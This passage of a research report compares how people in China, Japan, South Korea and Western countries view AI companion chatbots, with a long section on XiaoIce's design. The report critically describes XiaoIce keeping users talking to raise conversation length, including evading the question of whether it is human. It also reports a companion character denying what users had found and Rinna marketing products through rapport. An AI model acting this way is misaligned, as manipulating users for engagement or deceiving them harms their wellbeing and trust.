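Countries differed in their general view of chatbots. Nigerian participants gave the highest ratings, Indian participants trusted chatbots more than Americans did, and Americans and Britons were about the same. But the researchers found no significant differences between countries in how people reacted to the companionship behaviour. This suggests that people in one country can view chatbots more favourably than people in another without being more favourable to chatbots that act like friends.

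The result is weaker evidence of a shared reaction than it sounds, because with an average effect of only 0.04, any differences between countries are likely to be small and hard to detect. All the participants read the conversations in English, and none of the four countries is in East Asia, so the study can't directly confirm or contradict the findings of Folk's group.

### Why the results conflict

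Much of the disagreement is probably due to participants doing different things. Folk's participants predicted their feelings, which people often do badly. Folk and colleagues acknowledge that East Asians and Americans might enjoy a real chat equally and differ only in what they expect. Participants who read a transcript saw the chatbot's sympathy directed at someone else. Japanese adults were more inclined than Americans to attribute human qualities to technology in general, but Japanese participants were in the less impressed group after a real chat. People can hold both views if the first is about what machines might be and the second is about the chatbot they have just used.

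The participants also differed in gender and age. Women made up 79% of Folk's students, while 70% of Ge's Chinese participants were men. In the American study by Anthis and colleagues, women reacted negatively to companionship behaviour, while men showed no significant reaction. Ge's Chinese participants were also about nine years younger on average than the European Americans. Results from student samples may not apply to middle-aged and older people who use companions.

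Recruitment can also create differences between countries. Folk and colleagues recruited their American adults through one online service and their Chinese and Japanese adults through another. About 10% of the Americans failed a check that they had understood the scenario, compared with 29% of the Japanese and 34% of the Chinese participants. The main differences in the adult study remained when the researchers included everyone, but failure rates that far apart suggest that the panels or translations were not equivalent.

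"East Asia" meant China and Japan in Folk's adult study, Japan and South Korea in the ten-country experiment, and China alone in both papers from 2024. The findings would conflict less if researchers stopped using the label. Chinese participants were more favourable than Americans in every comparison that included them, except in the warmth and competence scores for social media posts and in ratings of how unnerving a chatbot friendship is. The Japanese results vary by measure, and there is very little evidence about South Korea.

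Western countries also differ from one another. In November 2025, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries for *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026). In the UK, 59% had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 49% in Spain and about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands. British and American users also viewed the practice more favourably than users in continental Europe. A study comparing China with the Netherlands might therefore find a wider gap than one comparing China with the United States. However, country accounted for only 4–6% of the variation in users' views, and the researchers concluded that personal characteristics such as age and social status mattered more.

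Two of those characteristics, religion and marital status, are relevant to the theories. Religious users were more favourable than non-religious users, and it made little difference whether they were Christian, Muslim or of another religion. This fits poorly with the idea that Christianity turns people against humanlike machines. Married people were more favourable than single people, which is not what we would expect if favourable views came from a need for company, although married people can be lonely too. Both findings cover only people who already used chatbots for support, so they can't show who avoids chatbots.

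### Translated questions and answering habits

A translated questionnaire may not measure the same thing as the original. Researchers can test for this if they have several questions on the same subject. They check whether the answers group together in the same way in both languages, whether each question is equally closely tied to the underlying attitude, and whether people with the same attitude give the same answers. A questionnaire that passes these checks has measurement invariance. The ten-country experiment's main measure of human-likeness was a single question, so it can't be tested this way.

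Even a validated questionnaire can produce puzzling results. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how 200 people in mainland China rated videos of four systems with the ratings of 200 people who had taken the English version, most of them living in Europe. The two groups rated two empathetic companions about the same, but Chinese participants gave much higher empathy ratings to two ordinary apps that the researchers had designed to show no empathy. On emotional responsiveness, the groups' typical ratings differed by up to 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

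Chinese participants may really have seen more empathy in the plain apps. Schmidmaier and colleagues also point to differences in recruitment and to response style, a habit of using rating scales in a certain way regardless of the question. They cite research in which Chinese respondents gave fewer extreme negative answers than British respondents, but just as many extreme positive ones. If people in two countries find an app equally cold, but those in one move the slider to 5 and those in the other stop at 30, the averages will differ. The same habit could make Americans look more hostile to chatbots than Chinese people even if they are only blunter in their ratings.

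*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) corrects for differences in how people use rating scales by re-expressing each rating relative to that person's own average and spread. With this method, someone who rates a friend, a stranger and a chatbot 5, 3 and 1 would get the same scores as someone who rates them 4, 3 and 2. However, the correction also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel.

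Response style can't easily explain some of the findings about China, even without a correction for it. Avoiding the ends of a scale can narrow the gap between ratings of a stranger and a chatbot, but it can't put the chatbot ahead, as Folk's Chinese participants did. Ge's participants chose between two descriptions, so they had no middle option. Folk's Japanese participants showed a narrower gap than Americans but no clear reversal, so a habit of moderate answers could explain more of their result.

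## XiaoIce: how the first mass-market companion was designed

XiaoIce ("Little Ice") is a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China on 29 May 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT. Its designers explained how it worked and what they wanted from it in unusual detail. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) sets out the general idea, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the whole system. The designers wanted people to form long-term emotional connections with an AI companion, and they judged their success largely by how long conversations lasted.

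### From WeChat to a separate company

Li Di, who led the project, told the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) that it began in late 2013, when he was working on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Other companies were building voice assistants, but Li's team thought this was the wrong aim and gave its project the code name "Social Agent".

The chatbot first appeared on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. Tencent removed it a few days after the launch. The South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot* recounts the companies' public argument over the removal. Tencent said the chatbot threatened users' privacy because it could leak their chat history, and published screenshots of its "lewd language", according to a later South China Morning Post article. About a month after the removal, the chatbot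 reappeared on the social network Weibo, where it soon had more than 400,000 followers, according to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing* (2014). It returned to WeChat in August 2015, according to Gao's *XiaoIce gives Microsoft an intelligent 'edge' in battle with rivals* (2015).

By March 2016 XiaoIce had 40 million followers on Weibo and was presenting the weather on a Chinese television station, according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft released versions in Japan in 2015, the United States in 2016, and India and Indonesia in 2017. It also added image recognition and, later, voice calls in which the user and the chatbot could talk at the same time.

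In November 2016 Microsoft confirmed to Fortune that it filtered "a range of topics" on XiaoIce, but would not say which. Tencent later removed XiaoIce from its chat app QQ, along with BabyQ, a chatbot that had said it did not love the Communist Party. XiaoIce then lost its place on WeChat for a second time. Its behaviour therefore reflected what platforms and the state would tolerate as well as what Chinese users enjoyed.

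In July 2020 Microsoft turned XiaoIce into a separate Chinese company under its former executive Harry Shum, an author of both papers. Microsoft kept a small share, and the staff shrank by two thirds, according to Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020). By August 2021 XiaoIce was back on WeChat, where users could build a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend and exchange texts, voice messages and photos with it. A 26-year-old user told Chen (2021) that therapy was expensive and not necessarily effective, and that unloading her troubles on XiaoIce relieved a lot of pressure.

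XiaoIce largely missed the boom in large language models. In Li's account, which is one side of a dispute, Shum barred the team in 2023 from training such models in China, and Li lost his post in a struggle for control in 2024. According to ifeng, the company was left trying to maintain its existing business in virtual humans and "digital employees". Li founded another company, Nextie, and in September 2026 began testing a product in which several AI agents can lose their temper with the user or refuse requests. He now thinks emotional companionship should not be a separate product, and that building a virtual boyfriend who can only chat is too small an aim.

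XiaoIce gave millions of Chinese people an early chance to befriend a chatbot, which may help explain why Chinese participants in later surveys viewed chatbots more favourably than Americans did.

### A persona based on polite users

Microsoft presented XiaoIce as a teenage girl. Reports from 2014 and 2016 gave her age as 16 or 17, Shum and colleagues as 19, and Zhou and colleagues as 18. In one of their sample conversations, a user asks whether she was also 18 last year, and XiaoIce replies that she made a wish to stay 18 forever.

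Zhou and colleagues say they based the persona on the conversations of millions of people. They labelled each person as having a "desired" persona or not, depending on whether the conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the people with desired personas were young women. The team therefore designed an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate, had a good sense of humour, and was "knowledgeable but self-effacing".

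This method identifies people who are polite online, who may not be the people others want to confide in. It would suit a company that wanted to avoid offensive replies, but it is weak evidence that Chinese users preferred a teenage girl to, say, a middle-aged man. The result also reflects a gender norm, that the ideal companion is a young woman who knows a lot and is careful not to show off. That norm was not specific to China, since Microsoft also gave its American chatbot Tay the persona of a teenage girl.

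### One message through the system

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 25-year-old salesman who is nervous because his company has entered him in a singing competition. XiaoIce reassures him and mentions that her idol is Ashin, the lead singer of the band Mayday. When the man says he is going to bed, XiaoIce tells him to go ahead and adds that she will see her idol in her dreams. He replies, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

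The empathetic computing module processes this message first. It produces a description of the conversation at that moment, which the engineers call the dialogue state and write as *s* = (*Q*c, *C*, *e*Q, *e*R). The four parts are:

- *Q*c, the user's message (the "query"), rewritten so that it makes sense on its own. When the man later says that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", the module replaces "him" with "Ashin".
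- *C*, the context, meaning what the two have already said.
- *e*Q, the user's state. Here the topic is music and Ashin, the man is asking for something, his opinion is neutral, and his mood has changed from sad and nervous to neutral. The module adds what it has stored about him, including his age, his job, his interest in singing and his quiet, serious personality.
- *e*R, the intended reply. It should stay on the topic, give information, and sound happy and positive. It should also suit XiaoIce's persona.

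Machine-learning classifiers infer most of the user's state, and hand-written rules use it to choose the tone of the reply. "Empathy" in this system therefore means labelling the user's mood and choosing a mood for the reply.

The dialogue manager uses this description to select which part of the system responds. It normally sends text to Core Chat, the component for open-ended conversation, and images to a component that comments on them. It can also activate one of 230 skills, such as reporting the weather or playing a song. A message with extremely negative feeling can trigger one of the emotional skills, "Comforting Me For 33 Days", which had been activated in more than 50 million conversations. The salesman's message triggers none of these skills, so it goes to Core Chat.

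Core Chat collects up to 400 possible replies from a database of earlier messages and replies, up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news articles, and up to 20 new replies written by a neural network. By 2018 the database included more than 30 billion message-reply pairs from XiaoIce's own conversations with users, and 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from those conversations. Much of XiaoIce's apparent personality therefore came from reusing earlier replies that had passed the designers' filters.

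A ranking program then scores the candidates on how well they suit the message, the earlier conversation and the intended reply. Core Chat picks at random from those above a certain score. If none scores high enough, it uses a line written by an editor, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" In this case XiaoIce answers, "Why not? You don't like him?"

The man says "Ah! Boring" and announces that he is going to bed, but he does not go. XiaoIce brings up one of Ashin's songs, plays it for him and offers to tell him when concert tickets go on sale. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success for the topic manager, the part of the dialogue manager that looks for signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "I see", and introduces a new subject. They explain that XiaoIce changed the topic because he was about to end the conversation, whereas a friend might have taken his plan to go to bed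 as a reason to say good night.

### Conversation as a decision process

The engineers modeled conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices with uncertain results. At each step the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward (a number for how good the result was), and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action in each state, so *a* = π(*s*).

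For XiaoIce, the state is the description that the empathetic computing module produces, the action is a skill or a reply, and the user's response determines the reward. A high-level policy selects a skill or Core Chat, a choice mathematicians call an "option", and a lower-level policy selects the individual replies until that part of the conversation ends.

The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected Conversation-turns Per Session (CPS), the average number of exchanges between the user and the chatbot in one conversation. The simplest way to picture this is to give each exchange a reward of 1. The total reward for a conversation is then its number of exchanges, *T*, and the best policy is the one that makes the expected value of *T* as large as possible:

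π* = argmax E[*T* | π]

Nobody solved this equation for XiaoIce as a whole. Zhou and colleagues call the formal model a useful guide to design and leave the joint training of all the components to future work. Instead, they ran A/B tests, which compare users who have a new feature with users who don't. They looked mainly at CPS and the number of active users, and also asked for feedback. They therefore "optimised" XiaoIce for CPS in the sense that they repeatedly chose features with this goal in mind.

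XiaoIce's engineers wanted to increase conversation-turns per session (CPS) over the long run, so they averaged it over periods of one to six months. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly asking "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but people soon tire of it and stop coming back. Skills that complete a task, such as giving a quick weather report, shorten the current conversation, but the engineers thought they would make users trust XiaoIce more and strengthen their bond with it.

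### What the 23 exchanges and 660 million users measure

Zhou and colleagues reported an average CPS of 23 and 660 million active users in July 2018. Both figures come from Microsoft's own records.

| Version released | Average CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
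| July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

The team calculated CPS from the conversations of millions of active users. For comparison, it reports 14.6 for the best systems in an Amazon chatbot competition, 1 to 3 for digital assistants and, from its own user study, 9 for conversations between people. The human figure is hard to compare with XiaoIce's because people end conversations to work, eat or attend to someone else, while XiaoIce was always available. A longer conversation is therefore not necessarily a better one.

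The figure of 660 million "active users" counts subscribed users, so "active" is a generous term. Shum and colleagues, writing around the time of the 2017 and 2018 versions, claim only "more than 100 million unique users". Both figures could be correct, because someone who subscribed on several platforms could be counted several times in the larger one. In 2021 Chen reported 150 million users in China. It is safer to conclude that XiaoIce reached well over 100 million people than that 660 million had a companion.

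When the team tested the empathetic computing module on Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, but the number of active users unexpectedly rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Emotional replies may have attracted people or brought them back without making each conversation longer. If the team had measured only CPS, it would have missed the effect of the module, which the designers considered the most important feature of the 2018 version.

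### Why a referral to a friend loses

In an invented example, a user writes that she has argued with her sister and feels awful. The chatbot can suggest that she call a close friend or ask her to tell it everything.

Suppose 70% of users leave 2 exchanges after the first reply and 30% stay for 10. The expected number of further exchanges is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. After the second reply, 20% leave after 2 exchanges and 80% stay for 20, so the expected number is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.4. A system that maximises conversation length will choose the second reply, even if everyone who rang a friend felt better afterwards.

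A long-run average makes the comparison fairer but may not change the result. Suppose the woman has ten conversations a month. Five are about personal troubles, and the other five last 20 exchanges each. Her average is 18.2 exchanges per conversation if the chatbot always invites her to tell it more, and 12.2 if it always suggests she talk to a friend. For the two averages to be equal, the referrals would have to lengthen her other five conversations from 20 exchanges to 32.

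She might be grateful for the advice and come back more often, but more frequent visits don't raise an average per conversation. They could help keep her among the active users, the team's other main measure. The engineers' argument for weather reports could apply too, since good advice also builds trust. But a friend gives people someone to talk to other than XiaoIce, unlike a weather report, which gives them a reason to return.

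The ratings used to train XiaoIce's ranking program also favoured longer conversations. People scored possible replies from 0 to 2. A reply earned 2 if it was empathetic, suited the persona and was likely to drive the conversation, and 0 if it was irrelevant or unempathetic and likely to end it. For a user with a stomach ache, a remark that exercise is healthy scored 0, a question about drinking hot water scored 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2. Because a single score covered both empathy and keeping the user talking, the scale had no obvious place for a kind reply that brought the conversation to a good end.

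### What the designers wrote about overuse

Zhou and colleagues recognised that XiaoIce could harm people who used it too much. They asked whether a user should remain in control if she was likely to hurt herself in the long run by isolating herself from everyone but XiaoIce. Their principle was that users should be in control unless the system detected possible harm to themselves or others. They also warned that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, which no real person could match, might give users unrealistic expectations and make them addicted.

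They described several safeguards. XiaoIce could force users to take a break after a very long conversation, and could suggest going to bed if someone tried to start a long activity at 2 a.m. They also wrote that XiaoIce "can never replace a human companion" and should help users connect with other people, for example through its group activities.

Some of their own examples show how weak these principles could be in practice. They say that designers should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine. Yet in the conversation they chose to illustrate a growing emotional connection, a user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and XiaoIce answers that he will know after chatting with her more. When he asks whether she is an AI chatbot, she replies, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." XiaoIce does not deny being a machine, but uses the question to keep him talking.

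The same tension appears in the longest conversations. The record in China was 7,151 exchanges over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about four a minute. Zhou and colleagues report such records as evidence that XiaoIce was achieving its goal of long-term relationships, then mention a 30-minute timeout to make people take short breaks "for the sake of the user's health". Shum and colleagues write that high CPS and long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". Without more information about the person, the 29-hour conversation could equally be a sign that something was wrong.

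A gentler example began after midnight in July 2016, when a woman told XiaoIce that she was exhausted from waiting for a late train and said good night. XiaoIce answered that it wasn't sleepy yet. It suggested going to bed in its next message, but the conversation continued for 34 exchanges and about half an hour, and turned to her loneliness and love life. Shum and colleagues say that she felt much better by the end. They may be right, but an equally long conversation that left her feeling worse would have had the same CPS.

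CPS would not have detected emotional dependence. Someone who has one conversation of 23 exchanges a week and someone who has ten a day both have a CPS of 23, and each counts as one active user. If a person stops seeing friends and so talks to XiaoIce for longer, CPS rises. It would fall only if the harm eventually made people's conversations shorter. The designers would have needed to ask users about their relationships, or at least look at total hours of use, to find the isolation that worried them.

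The breaks and bedtime suggestions were therefore separate limits on a system whose main measure rewarded longer conversations. China's 2026 rules go further and ban providers from making it a goal to replace social contact. Zhou and colleagues explicitly rejected that goal. But a company can discourage dependence in its principles and still choose features by a measure that improves when users become dependent.

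### Rinna, Tay and Zo

Microsoft gave its chatbots in other countries new names and personas but kept much of the same approach. Zhou and colleagues say they designed personas for each region from large collections of human conversation. They took topics from local sites, such as Douban in China and Instagram in the United States, and put the chatbots on apps people there already used, such as LINE for the Japanese version, Rinna, and Facebook Messenger for the American one. Zhou and colleagues report no change in the main objective between countries.

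Rinna appeared on Japanese television and radio, as XiaoIce did in China. It was also used to sell products. In one conversation, a user says he is hungry, and Rinna recommends biscuits, describes their coconut flavour, tells him to say "please give me a coupon" and sends him one from a grocery store. Shum and colleagues report that Rinna persuaded more people to buy than the store's usual coupons and advertising did. They suggest that this works because a long conversation reveals what someone wants. It may also work because the advice seems to come from a friend, in which case the company is profiting from the emotional connection.

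These results show that the approach could attract users outside China, but they provide little evidence of whether it worked equally well there. The country figures from Shum and colleagues are for the longest single conversations: 7,151 exchanges in China, 2,791 in the United States and 2,418 in Japan. Each record depends on one unusual user, and a chatbot with more users is more likely to have one.

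Microsoft released Tay, its first attempt in the United States, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot that would learn from the people it talked to. It was soon posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The company blamed a "coordinated effort" by some users, according to Santa Clara University's comparison of Tay and XiaoIce. A Microsoft executive apologised and said users had "exploited a vulnerability", according to a headline in Language Log's *AI for youth* (2016).

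People in China also tested XiaoIce's limits, so Tay's failure doesn't show that American users wanted to break a chatbot while Chinese users wanted a friend. Tencent's screenshots show that XiaoIce produced lewd replies within days of its release. Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) reports that in July 2014 a journalist from the newspaper *Southern Weekly* asked XiaoIce why she didn't get angry when so many people insulted her. Tay's presence on a public network doesn't fully explain its failure either, because XiaoIce had millions of followers on Weibo.

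The attack on Tay worked because Tay learned from strangers in public and repeated what they taught it. XiaoIce also reused its conversations with users, but according to Zhou and colleagues, its team removed inappropriate material and kept only replies that suited the persona. If a message contained improper content, XiaoIce could answer with a line written by an editor. Zhou and colleagues wrote this after Tay failed, so XiaoIce's filters may have been less strict in early 2016.

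Microsoft's next American chatbot, Zo, offers a better comparison because Microsoft changed the design but released it in the same country. Zo launched in December 2016, initially on the messaging app Kik. It still made mistakes, including telling a reporter that the Quran was violent, but Microsoft did not shut it down within a day, as it had with Tay. This suggests that Americans could use a social chatbot without forcing it offline. The comparison doesn't show whether Zo lasted longer because it was better designed, because its platform was less public, or because the people who had attacked Tay lost interest.

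The countries differ more clearly in what made a chatbot unacceptable, and to whom. In the United States, Microsoft withdrew Tay after public outrage at its racist output. In China, Tencent removed XiaoIce over privacy and sexual language, and later removed it again along with another chatbot whose replies had been disloyal to the Communist Party. None of these decisions was about whether people should form emotional bonds with a machine.

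## Companion products and their use in each country

People who want an AI for company can now choose between romance apps, interactive fiction, robots and general assistants such as ChatGPT. No survey seems to count these users the same way in China, Japan, South Korea and the West. The available figures come from companies, app trackers and polls that differ in their questions and respondents. They give a fair idea of which products people use and who uses them, but they are a poor basis for ranking countries.

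### China

Two of China's best-known companion apps are Xingye, from the AI company MiniMax, and Maoxiang, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. On both, users chat with ready-made characters or create their own. Soul is a social app where people, mostly under pseudonyms, meet strangers and look for dates. It added AI companions in September 2024, so its virtual boyfriend, "With-you", appears on the same platform as the human matches.

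With-you can exchange texts and voice messages with the user and hold phone-like calls. A bar on the screen fills as the user and the character grow "closer", and the user can pay to fill it faster. She can also buy the character virtual gifts and read a "Love Diary" that retells their conversations from the character's side. The character's public profile describes a man 188 cm tall who runs his own start-up and wants "a little princess to spoil".

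In *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) studied how people get on with this character. They interviewed 15 women and one gay man, aged 19 to 38, who had used With-you for at least three weeks in a row. They also analysed 56 of the character's public posts, and Lai kept a diary of daily conversations with it for about four months.

Participants liked the character mainly because it was always available and never judged them. One woman said that if she wrote at 2 a.m., it answered at once and she felt her emotions had been acknowledged. Another treated it as practice for real dating. A woman whose mother had died by suicide turned to it when her friends and family could not keep supporting her through her grief.

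Their main complaint was that With-you became intimate too quickly. It called one woman "baby" from the start, though she had expected them to grow close slowly. When another told it to slow down, it replied that it was her husband and asked why it couldn't express intimacy. Lai and Cheon call this "fast-food intimacy" and say it conflicts with *hanxu*, a norm of reserve under which people earn closeness gradually and often without words.

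This evidence is valuable because it covers how a companion should behave, whereas most surveys cover only whether people would want one. The cultural explanation is less certain. All the participants were Chinese, so the study can't show that Americans would have minded less. Readers in the *COMPANIONSIM* experiment, which did not include China, also rated a chatbot lower for claiming to have a relationship with the user. Many people, whatever their culture, may dislike pet names from someone they have just met.

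Participants also disliked the character's "bossy CEO" manner, which is based on a type of hero popular in East Asian romance. One woman said the character gave orders without considering her feelings. Another asked why a CEO wanted her to pay when he should be paying her. When a third confided in the character, it suggested that she buy a virtual "teddy bear ice cream".

Soul offers all its users the same AI boyfriend, and some found this out when other women posted their chats with the character and called themselves its wife. Lai, one of these users, wrote in a diary about feeling angry and betrayed. When Lai confronted the character, it denied everything and later insisted that it had only one wife. Some users clearly expected the character to be faithful, and Soul had encouraged this by advertising it as a boyfriend.

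Poor memory did further damage. With-you called one woman by a stranger's name and forgot another's conversation when she switched from text to voice. Users had to keep reintroducing themselves, which Lai and Cheon call "repair work". They contrast this with studies of other Chinese apps, whose users found forgetting harmless or even made a game of it. They attribute the difference to Soul's implicit promise of a boyfriend who remembers, combined with the few ways it gives users to check or correct his memory. People in one country can therefore react differently to the same fault, depending on what the product led them to expect.

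Some limits came from the state, which requires Chinese platforms to remove obscene content. When Lai made a mildly sexual joke, Soul withdrew the message and the character replied, "Please don't say that." One participant learned to use innocent phrases such as "husband, hug me" instead. Users' restraint on Soul is therefore partly a response to moderation, and researchers who studied only the chat logs could mistake it for modesty.

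A sample of sixteen people can't show how common these reactions are, particularly as the researchers recruited them on Xiaohongshu, a platform popular with young, urban, educated people. The number of With-you users is also unclear. Lai and Cheon refer to millions, but their figure of 29.4 million monthly Soul users dates from 2022, two years before the feature existed. Their other figure, 3.59 million, is the number of people who had joined discussions about romance on the app by 2024, and many of those discussions may have been about human partners.

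In a larger survey in 2025, the China Youth and Children Research Center questioned more than 8,500 Chinese minors, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they would rather chat with AI alone than have any conversation with real people.

The second figure is alarming if the children meant their answers literally, but Xinhua, the state news agency, does not give the full question or say who answered it. The 20% represents at least one child in five if it refers to all the minors, but about one in eight (20% of 60%) if it refers only to those who had used AI. A child could also agree with the statement after a bad day at school without having given up on people. Xinhua published the figure on the day China's companion rules took effect, as part of the case for them.

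### Japan

Japan is known for companions with a physical presence. Gatebox is a home device that displays an animated character inside a glass cylinder, and the character talks to the owner. Lovot, a small robot on wheels, doesn't speak, but its body is warm and it raises its arms to be picked up. Phone apps include Cotomo, which is for spoken small talk, and Loverse, a dating service whose matches are AI characters.

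Recent Japanese polls are mostly about general chatbots, which can also become companions. A 41-year-old woman in Aichi Prefecture used ChatGPT to create her ideal partner, a mature and slightly jealous man who always put her first. Ten days later she asked it to propose, and she later held a wedding, according to Asia Business Daily's *My Ideal Type Who Says What I Want to Hear*. When people objected that the AI was not a person, she replied that she had known that when she decided to marry it.

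The same article covers a survey by the sociologist Masahiro Yamada of 8,200 people aged 20 to 59. Among those who had used AI for personal purposes, 16.7% said they had thought they were in love with it (2.6% often, 6.6% sometimes and 7.5% rarely). About 60% felt some intimacy with AI, and 51% found it more comfortable to talk to than people.

Mitsui describes a 2025 poll by the advertising company Dentsu of 1,000 people aged 12 to 69 who used conversational AI at least once a week. When asked with whom they could easily share their feelings, 64.9% chose AI, 64.6% their best friend and 62.7% their mother. These regular users found AI about as easy to confide in as a best friend, but the sample was unlikely to include people who dislike talking to AI. Only 9.4% discussed romance with it, though 16.1% of those aged 12 to 19 did.

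Dentsu's May 2026 survey is more useful because its 3,000 respondents, aged 15 to 74, did not have to be AI users. Onoe reports in *Do People Prefer Talking to AI Over Other People!?* that 33.9% of respondents and 61.5% of those aged 15 to 19 often consulted AI. Of all those who often consulted AI, 43.6% (about 15% of the whole sample) preferred talking to AI over talking to people.

People who preferred AI were more likely than the average respondent, by over ten percentage points, to say they wanted to meet people and share experiences with friends. They were also much more likely to feel at peace in the digital world. Onoe suggests that they enjoy company but get tired of having to sense what others feel, and that an AI spares them the effort. This would fit the idea that AI appeals to people who find it hard to confide in each other, though the survey did not test it. Among those who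 often consulted AI, 70.6% also thought it was often wrong.

Japanese government figures show a large difference between the sexes in consulting AI about worries. In February 2026, a Cabinet Office consumer panel surveyed 1,442 users of generative AI online, with 103 men and 103 women in each age group. *Half Of Teenage Girls In Japan Use AI For Advice* (Bernama, 2026) reports that 52.4% of teenage girls consulted AI about their worries, as did more than 30% of women in their twenties to forties. The highest share in any age group of men was 29.1%. The figure for teenage girls represents 54 of 103 respondents, so if the sample were random, the true share could lie anywhere from about 43% to 62%, which is still well above the figure for any group of men.

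*1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports lower use, based on an interview survey. Interviewers approached 2,000 adults in June and obtained valid responses from 57.1% of them. Of these respondents, 30.8% used generative AI. Among those users, 12.8% told it their worries and complaints about love or work, which is about 4% of all respondents.

Dentsu's finding that 33.9% of people often consulted AI in May is hard to reconcile with Jiji's finding that only 30.8% used it at all in June. Some of the gap is due to age, because Jiji included people over 74 and Dentsu included teenagers under 18. Recruitment probably matters more, because people who answer online questionnaires are more likely to use AI than people an interviewer approaches. They may also find it easier to admit on a screen that they confide in a chatbot. If embarrassment explains part of the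 gap, that would suggest a norm against confiding in chatbots, but neither poll was designed to detect this.

Jiji's headline finding is that 24.9% think more advanced AI will replace their friends and families, which doesn't mean they approve. This expectation also has little to do with experience using AI. Adults under 30 were about twice as likely as people in their fifties to use generative AI (53.3% and 27.4%), but only slightly more likely to expect it to replace friends and family (32.5% and 31.4%).

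### South Korea

The leading Korean product, Zeta, is closer to interactive fiction than to a single virtual friend. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it in 2024, after a scandal ended the company's earlier chatbot, Iruda. Users play the main character in a continuing story, opposite characters such as gang bosses, rebellious classmates and brooding romantic heroes. One of the most popular characters is a school bully who insults and humiliates the user, according to *AI chatbot that simulates intimacy growing in popularity among South Korean teens*, a Korea Herald article reprinted in The Star.

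Someone who tries a new plot every evening may not have an AI companion in the sense used here. It is harder to exclude the users who, according to Scatter Lab, have spent more than 1,000 hours with one character over eight months, or about four hours a day.

Zeta often shows users two replies to choose between, and Scatter Lab trains its model on their choices. Many of these users are teenagers, so teenagers' tastes largely determine how the characters behave. Zeta's product lead told The Korea Herald that accuracy is not the point and that unpredictability makes the service fun.

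In June 2025, users spent an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day on Zeta, more than on YouTube or TikTok, according to the tracking service Mobile Index. In August, Scatter Lab reported that Zeta had about 900,000 monthly users, of whom 87% were in their teens or twenties and 65% were female.

Total use has grown since then. *제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지* (서, 2026) reports a lawmaker's statement that people spent 110 million hours on Zeta in February 2026, more than twice as long as on ChatGPT. At the 2025 rate of use per person, that would take about 1.4 million people using the app every day of the month. ChatGPT could still have far more users, since a student may spend five minutes on a homework question and three hours on a romance.

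About one in eight South Korean teenagers may have been using Zeta in August 2025, which is very high for an app that was little more than a year old. This assumes that about half of its 900,000 users were teenagers, the share given in the headline of 이 (2026), *'10대 이용자 절반' 제타 국감 증인 출석…AI 스타트업 업계도 촉각*. The Star estimates that as many as one in four teenagers could be using the app, but it treats all 900,000 users as teenagers, out of about 3.6 million South Koreans aged 12 to 19.

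By October 2026 politicians were criticising Zeta over heavy use and sexual content, and Scatter Lab had announced limits for young users. By the end of the year it plans to introduce a default limit of three hours a day and a spending limit of 100,000 won a month. *'관계형 AI'에 빠져든 1020… 과몰입·유해 대화 노출 주의보* (최 and 장, 2026) reports that the rival app Crack plans similar limits for 2027. The average user spent less than three hours a day on Zeta in 2025, so the time limit would restrict the heaviest users but not typical use.

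### The United States and Europe

The best-known American companion apps are Replika, which gives each user one customisable companion, and Character.AI, which offers many characters, as Zeta does. Both seem to have far fewer users than general assistants. Elon University's July 2026 report *The Rise of AI Companions*, which is unrelated to the 2025 study of chatbot users with the same title, found that 83% of the people it classed as AI companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 64% Google's Gemini and 8% Character.AI. Replika is not among the ten products in the published results.

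The polling firm YouGov carried out the survey in May 2026. It first identified adults who used AI language models, then asked whether they had used them for any of seven purposes in the past six months. These included companionship when lonely, romantic chat and discussing feelings, but also amusement. Anyone who chose at least one purpose counted as a "companion user", so a person who had used a model once, only for amusement, could be included. By this definition, 27% of American adults who use the internet were companion users.

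Percentages are lower for narrower questions. Among the 1,000 companion users in the final sample, 20% had turned to AI when they felt lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. In the same group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

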